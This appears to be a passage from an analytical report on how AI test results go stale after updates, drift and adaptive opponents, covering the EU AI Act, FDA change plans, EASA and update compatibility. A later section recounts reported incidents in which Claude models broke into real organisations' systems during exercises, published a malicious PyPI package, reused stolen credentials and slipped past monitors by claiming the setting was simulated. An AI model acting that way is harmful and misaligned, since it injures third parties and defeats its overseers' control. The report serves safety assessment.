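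Schnurr tests the definition on a retailer that bought a program to rank applicants for junior shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. This is probably a substantial modification, which would give the retailer the legal duties of a provider. Other changes are harder to classify, such as retraining on the last 12 months of applications or a vendor replacing the underlying language model. Their classification depends largely on how broadly the provider described its plans at the start, and Schnurr points out that providers can choose this strategically. A plan that mentions only "periodic retraining" could cover almost anything, but an assessor can check compliance with a plan that limits the drop in accuracy for any group of applicants to two percentage points.

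The definition also concerns changes to the AI system, but a supermarket that doubles each recruiter's workload may make every oversight test worthless without changing the system. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should list changes to oversight arrangements among those that can affect compliance. This would close a gap, although it would be hard to enforce against an employer that leaves a vacancy unfilled.

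Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased outputs. Human review does not necessarily break the loop. In an earlier example, the overseer's review raised the number of errors from 50 to 58, so a program that learned from the reviewed results would learn from data with more errors than its own output had. A provider that relies on users' corrections therefore needs to know how accurate those corrections are.

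Certificates from notified bodies last at most four years for the uses in Annex III and five for AI in regulated products. But providers of recruitment software assess it themselves, so they have no certificate to renew.

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under FDA guidance for AI devices finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new application. For a program that reads scans, a plan might allow retraining for new scanners if the retrained program still finds at least 94% of tumours in a set of images reserved for testing. The maker therefore has to set the pass mark before seeing the results.

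A fixed test becomes less reliable with repeated use, however. If the set contains 200 tumours, a retrained version that really finds only 92% of tumours still has about an 18% chance of passing with a score of 94% or more. If the maker tries ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 86%. The maker should use fresh images for the final check, or at least report how many versions it tried. A plan that tests only the program also won't show whether radiologists notice the new version's mistakes.

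#### Learning in service in aviation

The European aviation regulator, EASA, has not settled how to treat systems that learn while in service. Its March 2024 concept paper dealt with models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval. In June 2026 it proposed a third version, which adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Reinforcement learning does not have to happen in flight, since a developer can train a model in a simulator and then freeze it.

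In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists sensitivity to model updates as one way AI differs from conventional software. It suggests authorities ask how an operator will detect declining performance and changes in the data after approval. These are good questions, but not yet rules. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on EASA's first formal proposal closed in March, and a second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

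### When a more accurate update makes people do worse

Most of these rules concern whether an update has made the system worse. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated that an update can also make users perform worse even though it improves the system. Participants recruited online had a program's advice when deciding whether objects from an imaginary factory were defective. They learned which kinds of object the program got wrong and ignored its advice on those. When an update made the program more accurate but moved its errors to other kinds of object, the participants and the program together could do worse than before.

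In an invented example, an analyst reviews 1,000 images, 200 of them taken at night. The old program gets 100 wrong, all at night. The analyst has noticed this, so she judges the night images herself and makes 20 mistakes. She accepts the program's answers for the rest, which are all correct. The new program makes only 60 mistakes, 20 at night and 40 in daytime images taken in rain. If she still judges only the night images herself, the total rises from 20 mistakes to 60.

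Training could prevent some of the new errors. Suppose there are 100 rainy images and she would get ten of them wrong. If she learned to judge the rainy images herself and left the night images to the program, there would be 30 errors in total. This is still more than with the old program, although she would have half as many images to judge. If the new errors followed no pattern, she could not be trained to recognize which images to judge herself.

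Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility as

*cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right*

The old program in the example got 900 images right. If the new one gets all of those right except the 40 in rain, its compatibility is 860 ÷ 900, or about 96%. That sounds high for an update that triples the errors, so an assessor should also look at where the new errors fall. Developers can also train a new version with an extra penalty for errors that the old one did not make. When Bansal and colleagues tried this on data about reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, the updates became more compatible but sometimes less accurate.

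The participants were doing an artificial task, so the experiment does not show how large the effect would be among pilots or radiologists. These professionals may know their subject well enough to catch some errors they have not seen before, but they also have habits that took years to form.

Operators need time with a new version to learn its weaknesses. An analyst who checks 100 outputs a week from a program with a 4% error rate sees about four errors a week. If the program changes every week, that is too few to reveal a pattern in any one version. With an update every 13 weeks, the analyst would see about 52 errors from each version. Developers should group changes that affect operators into occasional releases, show operators examples where the new version behaves differently, and test the operators on those examples. They can release urgent security fixes separately if the fixes don't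 change the outputs.

At a January 2026 online consultation about the Geneva weapons talks, a few participants wanted the draft text to require new training after modifications to AI, according to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

### Drift

Model drift can occur without any update, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or applicants start writing their CVs with AI. Statisticians can compare incoming data with the training data and raise an alarm when they differ. Somebody still has to check a sample of outputs against the right answers to find out whether the system now makes more mistakes, because the alarm only shows that the data have changed.

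Drift takes longer to detect with small samples. Suppose a program's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, and a hospital checks 100 outputs a month and investigates if it finds ten or more errors. It has a 55% chance of investigating in the first month. If it checks 400 and investigates at 30 or more errors, the chance rises to about 96%. If the error rate had stayed at 5%, either rule would trigger an investigation in about 2% to 3% of months.

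Operators change too, as their skills fade and they come to trust the system more. An organisation can detect this only by measuring the operators' performance, for instance by planting a few errors every month and counting how many they catch. A hospital that checked only the program would not notice if its radiologists gradually stopped examining the scans.

### Opponents who adapt

Opponents, unlike weather or scanners, change in order to defeat a system. Suppose testers try the gun crews against ten kinds of decoy, equally often. Nine kinds never fool the crews and the tenth fools them in 10% of its trials, so the test report gives a failure rate of 1%. An enemy who discovers the weakness will use only the tenth kind, and the failure rate will rise to 10% although neither the gun nor the crews have changed.

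An enemy can also keep trying. If each new trick has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 works is 64%. A test team that tries five tricks has only a 23% chance of finding one that works. If it finds none, that means only that the team failed to find a weakness with the time and imagination it had.

Research on image recognition shows how easily testers can stop too soon. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 published defences against images altered to fool a neural network. Their inventors had tried to test them against attackers who adapt, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 by designing attacks for each defence. The people who build a system are probably not the best judges of whether it can be beaten.

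Opponents can also try to change how the crew behaves. They might set off false alarms for a month until the crew stops taking them seriously, and then attack. The gun's recorded accuracy would not change during that month, but the crew's reaction times might get longer.

The directive takes some account of this. A weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if the enemy countermeasures its designers expect differ substantially from those expected for the approved version. But the clause applies to modified weapons, so when an unmodified weapon faces a new enemy tactic, the relevant requirement is the separate duty to monitor the weapon's surroundings and decide when it needs more tests. Intelligence officers will often learn of the tactic first, so they need a way to tell the testers, and someone needs the authority to restrict the weapon in the meantime.

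### AI agents whose tasks nobody can list

Testers can at least specify what the gun is supposed to do, but a general-purpose AI agent may book travel and then rewrite a database. An agent with 20 tools can use them in 3.2 million different five-step sequences, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. Burugupalli and colleagues point out that conventional validation of computer systems relies on scripts with predictable results, whereas an agent can take different routes to the same goal. They want testers to repeat runs and include hostile scenarios. It is also hard to judge in law whether a change to a general-purpose system is substantial because, as Schnurr notes, these systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline.

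Four incidents show how far an agent's behaviour can depart from what its tests predicted. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of cases in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises, in which a model had to find a secret on a practice machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it available.

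In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the system it had entered was real. When researchers re-ran that model from points in the record, it usually carried on, so it may have stopped by luck. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

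Staff could have stopped any of these runs, which lasted between about ten and 34 hours, but they did not know they needed to. They therefore met the causal power condition for effective oversight but not the epistemic access condition. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching records afterwards, and found the fourth in August, seven months after it happened.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to the configuration mistake and to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. None had included an exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Some models can also recognise tests and may behave better in them than in use.

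Afterwards, Anthropic simulated such situations and tested several models in them. The table shows the share of runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action in a hacking exercise, and the share in which it tried to leave its permitted environment during other technical work.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
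| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

An assessor who had tested Opus 4.7 and applied the results to Opus 4.8 would have been wrong on both tests, overestimating one rate and underestimating the other. Neither test can replace the other, since Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its environment but took a harmful action in a third of the hacking runs. These percentages do not predict behaviour in use, because the software running the hacking exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour, and a model that treated the exercise as a simulation was right. The differences between versions are more informative than the percentages themselves, though Anthropic is cautious about the exact order.

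Tests can also miss small differences between versions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had previously seen between runs. Employees found this version more usable, so Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. Detecting such differences takes many runs. A developer needs about 1,100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% rate of harmful behaviour from a 4% rate.

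Anthropic was assessing its own products and has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It now says it relied too heavily on the models' statements. The same caution applies to any operator who asks an agent why it did something.

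Burugupalli and colleagues propose rating an agent's risk by the actions it could take if a control failed, not just by those its instructions allow. This would be useful in cases like these. The Claude models were supposed to have access to only a few practice machines, but they could reach the whole internet. An engineer could have discovered this in a minute by trying to open a web page from inside the exercise.

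### Ways to keep evidence valid

Freezing a version is the simplest way to make a test result last. It suits a pump or a gun whose surroundings change slowly. But a frozen system keeps its faults, including any security holes, and freezing it doesn't stop its surroundings from drifting or opponents from adapting. Buyers of AI services may not be able to freeze a version unless their contract stops the vendor from replacing the underlying model. They should also insist on being able to return to the previous version, so that operators have a working system if an update turns out to be bad.

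Narrow operating conditions reduce the number of situations to test. They are probably the best remedy for agents, because a company that cannot test everything an agent might do can still test one that only reads a single database and drafts letters for a person to send. However, the company loses much of the flexibility it bought the agent for. The limits also have to be physical or technical. The Claude models had a written limit of no internet access, but the network did not enforce it.

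In a staged release, a developer gives an update to a small share of users first. If a program makes a million decisions a week and one in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a release covering 1% of them, or 10,000 decisions, has a 63% chance of producing at least one such failure in the first week. The developer learns from the failure only if somebody notices it, and the people affected by those 10,000 decisions become test subjects. This may be acceptable for film recommendations and perhaps for drafts that a clerk will check, but not for a weapon whose first failure could kill someone.

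The proof for a simple runtime monitor, like the one on the factory cart, can remain valid through many updates. Monitors that are themselves AI have no such proof, so they need to be tested again for each new model. When Anthropic replayed three of the incidents, the classifier that screens agents' actions in its coding product would have denied 66% of the actions of Mythos 5 and 55% of those of Opus 4.7, but only 7% of the internal model's. Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged about 50% of the actions of Mythos 5 when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because it too accepted the claim that everything was simulated. Monitors built since then to detect escapes caught the behaviour reliably, but their developers knew what to look for, an advantage they will not have next time.

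Expiry dates cover changes that nobody notices, such as fading skills or a slow shift in the cases operators see. They also set a deadline that an organisation cannot avoid by calling each change minor. A date alone is crude, because three years may be too long for an agent that changes weekly and needlessly short for a simple alarm. It would work better as the latest limit, with some changes requiring an earlier retest. A test of a gun crew might expire after a year, or earlier if the classifier changes, the ship moves to busier waters or half the crew is new.
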